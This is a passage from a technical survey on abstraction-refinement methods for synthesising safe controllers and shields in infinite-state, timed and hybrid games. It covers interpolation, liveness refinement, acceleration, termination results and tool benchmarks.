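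Only the fourth call produced a new predicate. The step in that counterstrategy is possible when x is 0 but not when x is between 1 and 9. The program computes exactly when the step can happen and so finds the condition "x is at least 1". It uses quantifier elimination if the result involves later inputs. It also shortens each fact with an unsatisfiable core, as Walker and Ryzhyk do.

The controller allows only one action at each value of x, although at x = 5, for example, adding i would be just as safe as subtracting 1. Like the earlier loops, this one stops once it finds a winning controller, so a designer who wants a permissive shield would have to keep refining.

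Large numbers did not slow the loop down. In one family of tests, the controller had to stay with a new update for three rounds after each switch. The program took 2.9 seconds when x could go up to 100 and 3.0 seconds when x could go up to a million. Extra conditions increased the running time much more. An elevator that has to keep visiting every floor took 3.1 seconds for three floors and 185 seconds for ten. Sorting numbers by swapping neighbours took 3.7 seconds for three numbers and almost 19 minutes for four, and the program gave no answer for five within 13 hours. The program took 31 seconds to find a controller that keeps two connected water tanks between fixed levels.

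### Why checking single steps can go on forever

The program checks each step of a counterstrategy separately. It considers every x that satisfies the conditions before the step, including values that x never takes in the game. This can stop it from recognizing a genuine counterstrategy.

Suppose x starts at 1, the only update adds 1, and the controller must reach 0. The controller cannot win. The counterstrategy sets "x = 0" to false in every round, which is correct for 1, 2, 3 and so on. But the check covers all numbers other than 0, and adding 1 to −1 gives 0, so the program adds the predicate "x = −1". In the next pass it finds the same problem at −2, then at −3, and never stops. Maderbacher and Bloem note that the predicate "x is greater than 1" would settle the game, because adding 1 to a number greater than 1 always gives another number greater than 1.

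### From an impossible run to a predicate

Interpolation is a way of finding predicates that can produce such general conditions. It starts from a run that the simplified game allows but the real game does not. Suppose that x starts at 0 and the controller adds 1 once. The simplified game does not record the sign of x, so it allows x to be negative afterwards. With x₀ and x₁ for the values before and after the step, the run requires

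x₀ = 0 and x₁ = x₀ + 1,  then x₁ < 0.

The two parts contradict each other. An interpolant is a formula that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that occur in both. The two parts share only x₁ here, so the interpolant is a condition on the state at that moment, and the program can use it as a predicate.

Both "x equals 1" and "x is at least 0" are interpolants. "x equals 1" is the strongest, because it records everything the first part implies about x₁. "x is at least 0" is the weakest that still contradicts the second part.

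Either predicate rules out this run, but they differ on longer ones. If the program adds "x equals 1", the simplified game still allows x to be negative after two increments, because it records only that x is not 1 at that point. The program may then add "x equals 2", and so on. The predicate "x is at least 0" is true at the start and after every increment, so it rules out such runs of any length. A solver returns one of the possible interpolants, which may not be the general one.

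A longer run needs an interpolant at each intermediate state. For two increments, the constraints are

x₀ = 0 and x₁ = x₀ + 1,  then x₂ = x₁ + 1,  then x₂ < 0,

and the program needs one condition on x₁ and one on x₂. Computing them separately may not work. "x₁ is at least −1" and "x₂ equals 2" are both valid interpolants at their places in the run. But the numbers that are at least −1 and not equal to 2 form one block, which contains 0, 1 and −1. The simplified game can stay in this block for both increments and end at −1, so the false run survives.

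Sequence interpolants avoid this because each condition, together with the next step, implies the next condition. If the condition on x₁ is "at least −1", the condition on x₂ could be "at least 0", since the step adds 1. With these two predicates, the simplified game no longer contains the run.

### Reducing a counterstrategy to one run

Sequence interpolation requires a sequence of constraints in which each one shares variables only with its neighbours. A counterstrategy reacts to the controller's actions, so its runs branch wherever the controller has a choice. To interpolate, the program must therefore choose a single run, even though checking traces one at a time gave the wrong answer for the tank.

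*Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2025) can do this because its games start from one known state and the two players' choices determine every later value. Each condition that the environment sets is therefore either right or wrong at each point of a run, and one wrong value shows that the counterstrategy is spurious. The counterstrategy is genuine only if the conditions are right in every run.

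Suppose the tank starts at level 5. In the one-block game, the environment's strategy is to answer "on" with an overflow. In the real tank, "on" leads to level 6 or 7, so a run with this one action refutes the strategy. The earlier difficulty arose because the block stood for nine possible starting levels, and each reply worked from some of them.

To find such a run, Azzopardi and colleagues combine the counterstrategy with the real game and use a model checker to test whether the conditions always match the numbers. If they do not, the checker returns a finite run in which only the last step is wrong. This search always ends for a spurious counterstrategy but may not end for a genuine one in an infinite game. The check follows only values that x can actually take, so it never considers −1 in the game that starts at 1 and only adds.

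Their main example is an elevator. While the door is open, the environment can move the target up or down one floor at a time. Once the door closes, the controller can move the elevator up or down one floor or leave it where it is. The controller has to reach the target again and again, provided that the door keeps opening and closing. The first simplified game records only whether the elevator is below, at or above the target.

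In the first counterstrategy, the environment moves the target up one floor and closes the door. The controller moves the elevator up one floor, and the environment still sets "below the target" to true, although the elevator has arrived. Interpolation on this run gives the predicate "the target is at most one floor above". This predicate does not help if the target is two floors above. Because the building has unlimited height, continuing this way would mean listing the distances one by one without end.

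### Learning that a loop ends

Azzopardi and colleagues call the addition of such predicates safety refinement. They combine it with liveness refinement, which adds the fact that some repeated behaviour must end:

1. The program looks for a point in the false run where the counterstrategy's machine returns to an earlier state. The steps in between form a loop that the environment could repeat forever in the simplified game.
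2. It writes the loop as a small program. For the elevator this is "while the elevator is below the target, move up one floor".
3. It makes the loop more general by dropping variables that do not affect when the loop ends. It first lets the loop start from any state, and if that fails, only from states that match the conditions before the loop.
4. It uses a separate tool to try to prove that the loop always ends.
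5. If the proof succeeds, it adds yes-or-no variables that track the play's position in the loop, and a rule that the play must leave the loop again and again unless it pauses there forever.

The exception for pauses matters because the players may interrupt the loop without changing its numeric values. For example, the elevator can stay at its floor forever, even though moving up must end.

The elevator needs one such fact for moving up and another for moving down. With both, the synthesis tool finds a controller. Each fact covers every distance to the target, whereas the interpolant covered only a distance of one floor.

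The program can also add some facts of this kind before the first call. For example, an integer variable that decreases infinitely often but increases only finitely often must eventually drop below every bound in the game. A later section explains this technique, called acceleration.

Azzopardi and colleagues also reduce how much extra predicates slow synthesis. Most programs of this type use a separate yes-or-no variable for each predicate, and synthesis time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. But predicates about the same quantity overlap. The conditions x ≤ 0, x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 10 divide the number line into four intervals, which two variables can encode. With n such predicates, there are n + 1 intervals instead of 2ⁿ combinations.

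### Predicates that interpolation cannot find

An interpolant contains only variables shared by neighbouring parts of the run. The environment chooses a new input in every round, so an input never occurs in two neighbouring parts, and interpolation cannot produce a predicate about it. *sweap* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman, 2026), the paper on the current version of the tool, gives an example in which x takes the value of the input i. The environment wants x to be 7 in the next round, but the simplified game records only whether i is at least 0. The missing predicate is "i equals 7". When interpolation yields nothing new, the tool uses quantifier elimination to remove the other variables from the false run, which leaves conditions on the inputs.

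Rodríguez and colleagues use quantifier elimination instead of interpolation for rules that refer to the previous round. Suppose the environment always picks an x below 10, and the controller must have picked a y greater than x in the previous round. The controller wins by always picking 10. But their program replaces "the previous y" with a new variable y′ that the environment sets, so the environment can break the rule by playing x = 9 and y′ = 9, whatever the controller did.

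This kind of move needs an x that is at least y′ and below 10. The program eliminates x to find when such an x exists, which gives the condition y′ < 10. Since y′ stands for the previous y, the program adds the fact that if y′ is below 10 now, then y was below 10 one round earlier. With this fact added, the environment can no longer make the move after the controller has played 10. Rodríguez and colleagues call such facts reactive tautologies, because they follow from the meaning of y′ and hold in every play.

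The logic that Rodríguez and colleagues use is also better suited to shields than Maderbacher and Bloem's, in which the controller chooses from a finite list of updates that each set an exact value. A shield that replaces the learner's output needs a range of permitted values, and Rodríguez and colleagues point out that exact updates would force it to use a single value. Their rules can include inequalities, such as "the new level is at least 5 units above the old one".

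### Letting the controller set the conditions

The environment can win some games without having a finite counterstrategy, because setting the conditions correctly would take unlimited memory. In an example from the *sweap* paper, the controller can first move x up or down by 1 as often as it likes, but must eventually enter a second phase, which it can do only when x is at least 0. In each round of that phase, the environment adds any whole number to x, and the controller has to keep x below 10. The environment wins by adding 10.

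During the first phase, however, the environment has to keep setting "x is at least 0" correctly. If the controller moves down many times and then up again, the environment must detect when x returns to 0. This requires counting, so no finite set of predicates is enough.

The tool therefore also solves a second version of the game, in which the controller sets the conditions on x and the environment sets only those on its own inputs. In this version the environment can win with a finite strategy, by adding at least 10 once the second phase begins. As with Walker and Ryzhyk's upper estimate, this result is reliable because the controller loses even when every uncertainty is resolved in its favor.

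### How many games the tools solve

In their 2025 paper, Azzopardi and colleagues compared their tool with five others on 81 games that use whole numbers, allowing 20 minutes per game. Some tools only determine which player wins, while others also produce the winner's strategy, which is harder.

| Tool | Games with a strategy | Games with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| temos | 0 | – |
| raboniel | 12 | – |
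| rpgsolve | 15 | 37 |
| rpg-STeLA | – | 31 |
| tslmt2rpg | 36 | 54 |
| Azzopardi and colleagues, without acceleration | 31 | 31 |
| Azzopardi and colleagues, with acceleration | 61 | 61 |

Raboniel, Maderbacher and Bloem's tool, refines only with safety facts. Temos adds some facts about loops, but it builds a single simplified game and gives up if the controller does not win it. Rpgsolve implements the method of *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)* (2023), which computes winning regions without a separate synthesis tool. Tslmt2rpg translates temporal rules into games for rpgsolve.

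The difference between the last two rows is the contribution of the facts added before the first call. Without them, the tool with both kinds of refinement solved fewer games than tslmt2rpg. Azzopardi and colleagues also wrote 15 games with goals that the other tools could not express, such as the elevator's. Their tool solved 12 of these with acceleration and 10 without. In 11 games, acceleration made the first simplified game precise enough to give the verdict at once. No experiment measures the contribution of interpolation separately, and the tool tries liveness refinement first.

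The 2026 version solved 84 of 95 games within 10 minutes, while a configuration close to the 2025 version solved 65. A newer synthesis tool accounted for seven of the 19 additional games. Letting the controller set the conditions accounted for the other 12, which are about half of the 23 games in the set that the environment wins.

The 2026 paper also compares the tool with Issy, which works on infinite games directly. On 200 games that the controller wins, the new tool found a strategy for 165 and Issy for 126. This comparison favours the new tool because Azzopardi and colleagues ran both of its versions on each game and counted the faster result, and because the new tool needs at least 40 gigabytes of memory, more than Issy needs. Issy was faster on many small games because the new tool takes a few seconds to start.

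## When refinement is guaranteed to stop: finite, timed and hybrid games

The tools in these comparisons ran out of time on some games. The comparisons use games with unbounded whole numbers, on which a refinement loop may keep splitting blocks forever. The loop is guaranteed to stop if every block it could create belongs to one finite family of sets. Such a family exists for every finite game, for games with clocks, and for some games whose variables follow differential equations.

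### The termination theorem

A finite region algebra is a finite family of state sets that is closed under Boolean operations and under the controllable predecessors of both players. Its regions are the minimal nonempty sets in the family. They partition the state space, and every set in the family is a union of regions.

According to Neis, de Alfaro and Roy's algorithm, which sorts blocks into winning, losing and undetermined, stops whenever the game has such an algebra. To see why, suppose that the algebra contains the safe states, the starting states and the first blocks. The algorithm splits an undetermined block B into

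B₁ = B ∩ CPreₑ(S \ May),  B₂ = B \ B₁,

where S is the set of all states, CPreₑ is the environment's controllable predecessor, and May contains the states not yet proved losing. May is a union of blocks, so it belongs to the algebra. Its complement, the predecessor of that complement, and both parts of B then belong to the algebra too. Every block is therefore a nonempty union of regions at all times. Each split adds one block, so with N regions and k blocks at the start there can be at most N − k splits.

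A second bound, often much smaller, is the number L of regions that are safe but losing. Each split settles at least one such region, just as it settles at least one such state in a finite game, so there can be at most L splits. The bound still holds if a designer keeps splitting until no block is undetermined, as a shield requires.

The program only has to represent the sets that arise during the computation and compute their predecessors. It does not have to construct the algebra or determine how many regions the algebra has.

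### What counterexample-guided loops need

The loop of Henzinger and colleagues needs a stronger condition because Shatter, its splitting operator, works on single actions. For each action a, the algebra must contain the set of states where a is available and, for every set X in the algebra, the set Pre(a, X) of states from which a can lead into X. Dahrendorf's version of the condition guarantees that the loop stops if the game is finite or if certain equivalence relations divide its states into finitely many classes. Every spurious counterstrategy causes at least one real split, so the number of refinements is again at most N − k.

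The water tank shows how much the two conditions can differ. The controller can stay within the nine safe levels from any of them, so they form a single region for de Alfaro and Roy's algorithm. For single actions they form nine regions, because "off" can lead to a dry tank only from level 1, and to level 1 only from levels 1 and 2. Continuing this way separates every level from the next. Yet the counterexample-guided loop stopped after one refinement, with levels 2 to 7 still in one block.

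An infinite game can also satisfy the stronger condition. In the tank with real-valued levels, the sets that the loop can produce have boundaries only at whole numbers, because both actions and the largest draw move a boundary by a whole number. These boundaries divide the safe levels into 19 regions, which are the whole numbers 1 to 9 and the ten open intervals around them.

If the pump adds √2 units instead of 2, the boundaries can move down by √2 and up by 1. Repeating these moves gives infinitely many boundaries between 0 and 10, so no finite algebra exists. The loop still stops after one refinement, because cuts at 1 and at 10 − √2, about 8.59, are enough for the controller to win. The theorem's condition is sufficient for stopping, but refinement may also stop quickly in games that fail it.

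Loops that take their predicates from interpolation are no longer guaranteed to stop on infinite games. In the tank with real-valued levels, a solver might return the predicate "the level is at least 7.3", which splits a region, so the number of regions no longer limits the number of blocks.

On a finite game, refinement stops whatever predicates are chosen, since at worst each state becomes its own region. This includes games whose variables are fixed-width numbers, but there the bound is very large. For the small device-driver game of Walker and Ryzhyk it is about 2⁹⁷, while the loop stopped with eight blocks. The theorem is therefore almost no use to a designer for predicting running time on finite games.

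### Clocks and regions

A timed game has finitely many locations and a few clocks. The clocks all run at the same speed and take real values. A move between locations can depend on how a clock compares with a whole number, and it can reset clocks to 0. Each move belongs to either the controller or the environment. A state consists of a location and the value of every clock, so there are infinitely many states.

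For example, suppose a boiler bursts if it goes more than 10 seconds without venting, and its valve jams after 6 seconds without venting. A clock x measures the time since the last venting. The controller can vent while x ≤ 6, which resets x to 0. The winning region is x ≤ 6. When 6 < x ≤ 10, the boiler is still safe, but the controller can no longer stop it from bursting.

Clock regions make such games finite. Two settings of the clocks belong to the same region if they agree on three things:

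- the whole-number part of each clock, except that all values above the largest number the game compares that clock with count as equal;
- which of the remaining clocks show a whole number exactly;
- the order of the remaining clocks' fractional parts.

The third condition determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. With x = 1.2 and y = 0.7, y reaches 1 before x reaches 2, as it does with x = 1.4 and y = 0.9. With x = 1.8 and y = 0.7, x reaches 2 first, so this setting belongs to a different region.

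These regions form a finite region algebra when the safe states are also a union of regions. Every comparison has the same result throughout a region, and resetting a clock maps each region into a single region. As time passes, all the states in a region pass through the same later regions in the same order, though at different moments. If a player can force the play from one state into some union of regions by waiting until a certain region and then acting, the same plan works from every other state in the starting region, because the opponent has the same chances to interrupt. The controllable predecessor of a union of regions is therefore also a union of regions.

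The boiler has 22 regions: the whole numbers 0 to 10, the ten intervals between them, and everything above 10. Two clocks that both run up to 10 have 684 regions. If the designer measures time in milliseconds instead, the boiler has 20,002 regions and the two-clock game has about 600 million.

The choice of time unit does not affect the refinement loop. The loop starts with one block for x ≤ 10 and one for x > 10. In the first pass, it finds that x will exceed 10 from every state with x above 6, whatever the controller does, so it splits off these states. In the second pass, it proves the block x ≤ 6 winning. One split is enough whether the bound L is 8 (in seconds) or 8,000 (in milliseconds). A loop needs many splits when the losing part grows in many small steps, as in the real-valued tank without a pump, where each split adds one unit of level to the losing part.

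Programs usually compute with zones rather than listing regions. A zone is a set given by bounds on clocks and on differences between two clocks, such as "x ≤ 5 and y − x ≥ 3". *Abstraction Refinement Algorithms for Timed Automata* (Roussanaly, Sankur and Markey, 2019) explains that a program can store a zone as a table with one bound for each ordered pair of clocks, counting an extra clock that always shows 0. The basic operations take time proportional to the cube of the number of clocks. The boiler's lost states form a single zone whatever the unit. When a set is not convex, the program stores it as a list of zones.

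### Winning by stopping the clock

A controller could exploit the rules of a timed game by proposing ever shorter waits. With the boiler at x = 8, it could propose to wait one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The waits add up to two seconds, so x never exceeds 10 even though the play has infinitely many rounds. No physical controller can do this, so the rules have to exclude it.

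Geeraerts, Herbreteau and colleagues (2025) build on a rule that assigns blame. In each round, both players propose a delay and an action, and the shorter delay takes effect. In an infinite play whose total time stays bounded, the controller loses if it was to blame infinitely often. Because the program has to track blame, even a safety game becomes a parity game, in which every state has a number and the controller wins if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

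Their algorithm solves such a game by solving smaller games inside it, and it terminates because each smaller game has at least one region fewer. The proof uses regions, but the computation uses zones, which recording blame can split. In their example with two clocks, the predecessor of one zone, meaning the states from which the environment can force the play into it, takes at least three zones to describe, because the controller could act first in some of those states and take the blame. Repeating this step could split the zones down to single regions. Geeraerts and colleagues therefore do not blame a player who waits long enough to leave the current region. Under this rule, the predecessor in the example is a single zone.

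Geeraerts and colleagues tested a prototype on artificial games with one clock, 3n + 1 locations and 3n(n + 1) moves. Running time grew linearly with the number of moves. The number of recursive calls did not depend on n. It was 37 in the main version, 28 with the tightest time limits in the locations, and 45 with the loosest. The version with 45 calls was the fastest, so the number of calls is a poor guide to running time. Running time grew exponentially with the number of clocks, as the number of regions would suggest. They offer these tests as a general idea of how the algorithm behaves. The algorithm does not refine an abstraction.

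### Refinement loops for timed systems

A timed game can be abstracted by merging locations and leaving the clocks exact. Roussanaly and colleagues mention an earlier loop of this kind, which solves each merged game and analyses the resulting strategies to decide what to separate. If the program solves each merged game exactly, with regions or zones, it only has to refine the grouping of locations, and a game with m locations allows at most m − 1 splits. *State-Space Abstractions for Parametric Timed Games* (Dahlsen-Jensen, Petrucci and van de Pol, 2026) describes Synthia as another tool that synthesizes controllers for timed games by abstraction refinement.

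Most refinement work on clocks concerns verification, where there is no opponent and a single trace is a complete counterexample. Some of these methods remove clocks and other variables from the model and restore them when a false trace depends on them, so they need at most one refinement per removed item. Roussanaly and colleagues object that a well-designed model rarely contains a clock it doesn't need, so refinement usually restores everything.

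Their own method keeps all the clocks but limits the bounds that a zone may use. Suppose a zone may compare x only with 2 or 3, y only with 2, and x − y only with −1 or 2. The zone in which both clocks lie between 1 and 2 then grows to the smallest allowed zone that contains it, in which both clocks are at most 2 and x − y is at least −1. The lower bounds on x and y disappear because a zone may not compare either clock with 1.

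When the enlarged zones produce a false trace, the program finds two zones that do not overlap: at some point on the trace, one contains the states that the system can really reach there, and the other contains the states that could continue to the error. It then computes an interpolant, here a zone that separates the two, and allows the bounds that define it. One bound is not always enough. Take these two zones over clocks x, y and z:

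- z = 0 and x = y;
- y ≥ 2, z ≤ 2, y − x ≤ 1 and x − z ≤ 1.

The two zones do not overlap, because the first zone and y ≥ 2 imply that x is at least 2, while z = 0 and x − z ≤ 1 imply that x is at most 1. No single bound separates them, but the pair y ≥ 2 and x − z ≤ 1 does. Roussanaly and colleagues prove that half as many bounds as clocks are always enough, counting the extra clock that is always 0, and give an algorithm that finds the smallest set in time proportional to the fourth power of the number of clocks. They observe that a few bounds are often enough to prove a system safe. If the program uses only constants up to a fixed limit, it can add only finitely many bounds, so the loop stops.

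To carry this method over to games, a program would have to take the bounds from a whole counterstrategy instead of a trace.

A counterstrategy can also refine a quantity other than the blocks. *A Parametric Counterexample Refinement Approach for Robust Timed Specifications* (Traonouez, 2012) approximates the largest timing error that a controller can tolerate, without splitting any states. In its example, a coffee machine must serve the drink at most 6 time units after the customer chooses it. The customer may insert the coin exactly at time 6, which leaves no time to pour the coffee, so meeting the specification requires perfect timing that no real machine has. The loop solves a timed safety game for a given error. If the controller loses, the program extracts the environment's strategy, treats the error as an unknown, and uses the strategy to narrow the range of errors that might be tolerable.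 Then it solves the game again.

### When the time bounds are unknown

The number of regions in a timed game depends on its largest constant. In a parametric timed game, some constants are unknown, and the task is to find all the values for which the controller wins. No single finite set of regions works for all parameter values, and no algorithm can solve every such game. Dahlsen-Jensen and colleagues use a procedure that eventually finds each winning parameter value but may never stop.

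In their games, the controller must reach a target. The procedure explores zones forward from the start and computes winning states backward. They enlarge or combine zones to reduce their number, and prove that this does not change the result. The enlarged zones only determine which states the procedure explores. It still computes predecessors from the original moves, as de Alfaro and Roy do, so a state counts as winning only if the controller can win from it in the original game. The method needs no refinement loop because the coarser zones cause no false verdicts.

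The table compares three of their methods on two kinds of game. In the first, a scheduler must let several devices transmit data without congestion while an adversary with a limited energy budget delays them. In the second, a robot moves metal plates between conveyors and a press, and two plates must never share the buffer. "Discard" is the earlier method, which drops a new zone if an explored one contains it. "Merge" also replaces two zones with their union when the union is convex. "Octagon" keeps one zone per location, bounded by limits on single variables and on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. Each entry gives the running time in seconds, limited to 1,200, and the number of explored zones.

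| Game | Discard | Merge | Octagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 devices, limit 3 | 679 s, 25,694 | 50.2 s, 4,416 | 24.3 s, 1,438 |
| 4 devices, limit 2 | 238 s, 34,896 | 128 s, 16,484 | 49.8 s, 8,952 |
| 4 devices, limit 3 | timeout | timeout | 334 s, 9,592 |
| 4 plates | 23.2 s, 7,822 | 2.31 s, 973 | 3.91 s, 684 |
| 5 plates | 111 s, 26,749 | 6.14 s, 2,073 | 13.8 s, 1,360 |

Without even the discarding step, the program timed out on two plates. No method solved four devices with a limit of 4.

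The method with the coarsest zones keeps a single zone per location, containing everything the location's own time limits allow. On three devices with a limit of 3, it explored 1,438 zones, as many as the octagon method, but took 475 seconds instead of 24.3. Dahlsen-Jensen and colleagues suspect that the larger zones add moves that are impossible in the real game, so the program keeps updating states that do not matter. Plain boxes, which bound each variable separately, timed out on every robot game with more than one plate. Dahlsen-Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that two families of games are a narrow basis for ranking the methods.

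### Variables that follow differential equations

In a hybrid game, variables can change at rates other than 1, as the temperature in a room does. The counterexample-guided algorithm of Henzinger and colleagues can run on such games, but whether it stops depends on the equations that describe how the variables change.

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2001), in *Symbolic algorithms for infinite-state games*, sort infinite games into four increasingly restrictive classes according to which objectives a program can solve by computing with sets of states. In the first class, it can solve all safety and reachability objectives, which is enough for a shield. In the second, it can solve all ω-regular objectives, such as returning to a state again and again. The third and fourth classes allow nested combinations of such objectives. Each class corresponds to a way of treating states as equivalent,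 with finer equivalences for the stricter classes. The paper gives examples from hybrid control for all four.

They also prove that their algorithm for constructing winning strategies terminates on every game in the second class, so it terminates for rectangular hybrid systems. In a rectangular system, the rate of each variable lies between two constants, which may differ from location to location. A timed game is the special case in which every rate is exactly 1. If moves can happen at any moment, the system must also be initialised, meaning that any move that changes a variable's rate bounds also resets that variable. Without this condition, no algorithm can decide in general whether a system can reach a given state, even when there is no opponent.

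The condition is unnecessary if the controller acts only at whole time units and every variable stays within fixed bounds. The real-valued tank is such a game. Its level rises at a rate between 1 and 2 with the pump on and falls at a rate between 0 and 1 with the pump off. The rates change without a reset, but every boundary still moves by a whole number over one time unit, so there are finitely many regions. The argument also works for several variables, because each moves independently, and for rational constants, because a change of units turns them into whole numbers. But if a variable can rise and fall without limit, it can act as a counter, and there may be infinitely many regions.

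O-minimal games allow much more complicated equations but require simpler moves between locations. Every move resets all the continuous variables to values from a fixed set, regardless of their earlier values. Any subset of the real line that the game's formulas can define must also be a finite collection of points and intervals. Polynomials meet this condition, but a sine wave that runs forever does not.

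The resets make the computation of the winning region finite. Suppose a round lasts until the next move between locations, and the environment chooses the values after a reset. To decide whether the controller can stay within a set Y for another round, it is enough to know which moves are certain to land in Y. As the iteration shrinks Y, moves can drop off this list but never return. With m moves, the list can change at most m times, so the iteration stops. Each step must also be computable, which is known for polynomials but not for every o-minimal class.

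Refinement is not guaranteed to stop for general differential equations. In *Verification of Hybrid Systems Based on Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues refine a finite model of a hybrid system when model checking is inconclusive. Their method is for verification, so it does not model an opponent making choices.

*Timed Game Abstraction of Control Systems* (Sloth and Wisniewski, 2010) translates a control system into a timed game. It divides the state space into cells so that, under each control the designer allows, the system crosses every cell boundary in only one direction. A clock then records how long the system can stay in a cell. For example, let x change at the rate −x + u, where u is the control. With u = 2x, the rate is x, so the system leaves the cell from 1 to 3 at 3, after at most ln 3 ≈ 1.1 time units. With u = 0, x falls towards 0 and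 the system leaves the cell at 1.

They give conditions under which a win in the timed game carries over to the control system, but they do not give a loop that refines the cells. Their timed games also update clocks in a more general way, which existing tools could not handle at the time. Even if a program could solve every such game, a loop that kept dividing the cells could run forever, because each division produces a new timed game with its own regions.

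## When refinement runs forever, and how acceleration can help

An infinite slide is a simple game on which refinement never ends. Its levels are 0, 1, 2 and so on, every round lowers the level by one, and level 0 is unsafe. Neither player has a choice, so the controller loses from every level.

Refinement with three verdicts starts with one block for level 0 and one for all the other levels. As on the finite slide, it then splits off one losing level per pass. After n splits, levels 1 to n have their own blocks, and one block still holds every level above n. That block stays undetermined, because all its levels except the lowest lead to another level in the same block. However long the program runs, infinitely many losing levels have no verdict.

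A designer who asks about a single level still gets an answer. For example, if play starts at level 1,000 and that level has its own block, the program proves that level losing after 999 splits.

If the controller wins, the program can run forever without answering even a question about one state. For example, if the slide extends to the negative numbers and 0 is still the only unsafe level, a play that starts at −1 falls to −2, −3 and so on, and never reaches 0. However, −2 and everything below it share a block with the positive levels. The program splits off 1, then 2, then 3, but the shared block always contains another positive level that leads to a losing one, so the program never proves −1 winning. The predicate "the level is below 0" would settle the game at once, but the splitting rule only cuts along the edge of the states already proved losing.

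### Why no method always stops

A better splitting rule would solve this game, but no rule can solve every game. The proof uses two-counter machines. Such a machine is a list of numbered instructions that work on two counters, a and b, which hold whole numbers of at least 0. Each instruction does one of three things:

- add 1 to a counter and go to a given instruction;
- test a counter, go to one instruction if it is 0, and otherwise subtract 1 and go to another;
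- halt.

These machines can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it ever halts.

Any such machine can be turned into a safety game. A state consists of the current instruction number and the values of a and b. Each round carries out one instruction, the players have no choices, and the only unsafe states are those at a halt instruction. The controller wins from the start exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that solved every safety game on whole numbers would therefore decide whether any given machine of this kind halts, which is impossible.

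*Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* cites this reduction as the reason its procedures may not terminate. Neither player has a choice in the game above, so the difficulty comes from the unbounded numbers and would remain without an opponent.

In these games, a program can eventually confirm every loss for the controller by simulating the machine until it halts. But no method can eventually prove every winning state winning, and a shield needs such proofs. If such a method existed, a program could run it alongside the simulation and always find out whether the machine halts, which is undecidable.

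The theorem shows that no single method stops with the right answer on every game. A method can still solve a particular game, or every game in a restricted class, such as those with a finite region algebra. It is also possible to build a method that always stops but sometimes answers "unknown", or one that is never wrong but sometimes runs forever. But no computable formula gives a designer a limit on how long to wait, because such a formula could be used to decide whether machines halt.

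### Swapping the players

Most techniques for infinite games concern reachability, where one player tries to force the play into a target set. They apply to safety games with the players swapped: the environment tries to reach the unsafe states, and the winning region W is whatever remains. With U for the unsafe states and CPreₑ for the environment's controllable predecessor, the computation is

A₀ = U,  Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ CPreₑ(Aₙ).

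Aₙ contains the states from which the environment can force a violation within n rounds. The remaining states form Yₙ, the shrinking set from the first section. The two computations are therefore equivalent, and both run forever on the infinite slide.

Swapping the players is safe only once the computation has finished. Every state in Aₙ is losing, but the states outside it may include losing ones that the program has not yet found. A shield built from the states outside Aₙ could guarantee safety for only n rounds. Refinement with three verdicts can be interrupted without this problem, because a shield can rely on the blocks already proved winning.

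### Adding infinitely many states at once

Acceleration lets a solver terminate on some games where plain iteration never would. For example, suppose a tank has no upper limit and is unsafe at level 0 or below. In each round, the controller adds 0 or 1 unit, then the environment removes up to 2. By always removing 2, the environment lowers the level by at least 1 per round, so every level is losing for the controller. Plain iteration finds only one new losing level per step, so it never terminates.

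The method in *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)* replaces the infinitely many steps with one argument:

1. Guess a quantity that falls, here the level x. If x falls by at least 1 in every round, it must eventually reach 0 or less.
2. Check that the program has already proved all levels of 0 or less losing.
3. Check that from every other level, the environment can force the next round to end at a lower level, whatever the controller does.
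4. Add all levels to the losing set at once. The next step finds nothing new, so the program stops.

An acceleration lemma records the guess as three formulas. For the tank, the base is "x ≤ 0", the step is "x′ < x", where x′ is the level after the round, and the conclusion is "every x". Any sequence that starts in the conclusion and follows the step must reach the base, and must stay in the conclusion until it does. With real-valued levels, "x′ < x" would not be enough, because the level could keep halving and never reach 0. The program therefore looks for quantities that fall by at least a fixed amount at each step.

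Games need the third check in addition to those used in ordinary verification. If the environment can remove at most 1 unit, the level still falls in plays where the controller adds nothing. But the controller can hold the level by adding 1 unit every round, so the check fails and the program correctly adds no states. Liveness refinement proves only that a given loop ends, and leaves the synthesis tool to determine which player can force the loop.

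The right move may also depend on what the environment does. In the paper's main example, the controller has to bring an integer x down to 42 or less. In each round the environment picks an integer i, and the controller either adds i to x or subtracts it. If i is 0, the controller wins immediately. Plain iteration finds x ≤ 42, then x ≤ 43, then x ≤ 44, and so on. Acceleration needs one lemma, because the controller can always lower x by subtracting i when it is positive and adding i when it is negative.

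A round may pass through several locations before it returns to the first. To check such a loop, the program splits that location into a start and an end and records the value of x at the start. It then solves the resulting smaller game, in which the player must reach the end with a lower value of x or reach a state already in the set. This smaller game may itself need acceleration.

The program leaves the lemma blank at first and collects the conditions that the checks impose on it, instead of trying lemmas one by one. It then looks for a simple quantity, namely a constant plus a sum of variables with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, and may restrict the lemma to part of the state space. A solver could return a lemma that is valid but too narrow, such as one that covers only x ≤ 100. Quantifier elimination avoids this by computing all the states that at least one suitable lemma covers.

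Acceleration adds only states from which the player really wins, so the result is exact whenever the program stops. The program may still run forever, and according to the paper, it is difficult to say on which games the program stops.

With a limit of ten minutes per game, the tool rpgsolve solved 45 of the 47 test games, including 20 of the 22 new ones, many of which need arguments of this kind. MuVal, a solver for fixed-point equations and the only competitor that could handle such arguments, solved 10 of those 22.

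Plain iteration solved all the safety games in the tests, so none of them needed acceleration. In the new games, the controller must reach a goal or return to one repeatedly. The evidence that acceleration helps with shields is therefore indirect.

In these tests, rpgsolve produced a strategy for only 5 of the 16 games in which the controller needed acceleration to reach or revisit a goal. This weakness matters less for shields, because in a safety game the environment is the player that has to reach something, and a shield needs only the region W, not the environment's strategy.

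### Building the argument from parts

In some games no single quantity falls in every round. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2026) gives an example in which a player must bring y down to 0. In each round the opponent chooses a number i and sets a switch to on or off.

- If the switch is on or x is at most 0, the player can lower y by 1, but x then becomes i, which may be huge.
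- Otherwise the player can lower x, and y stays the same.

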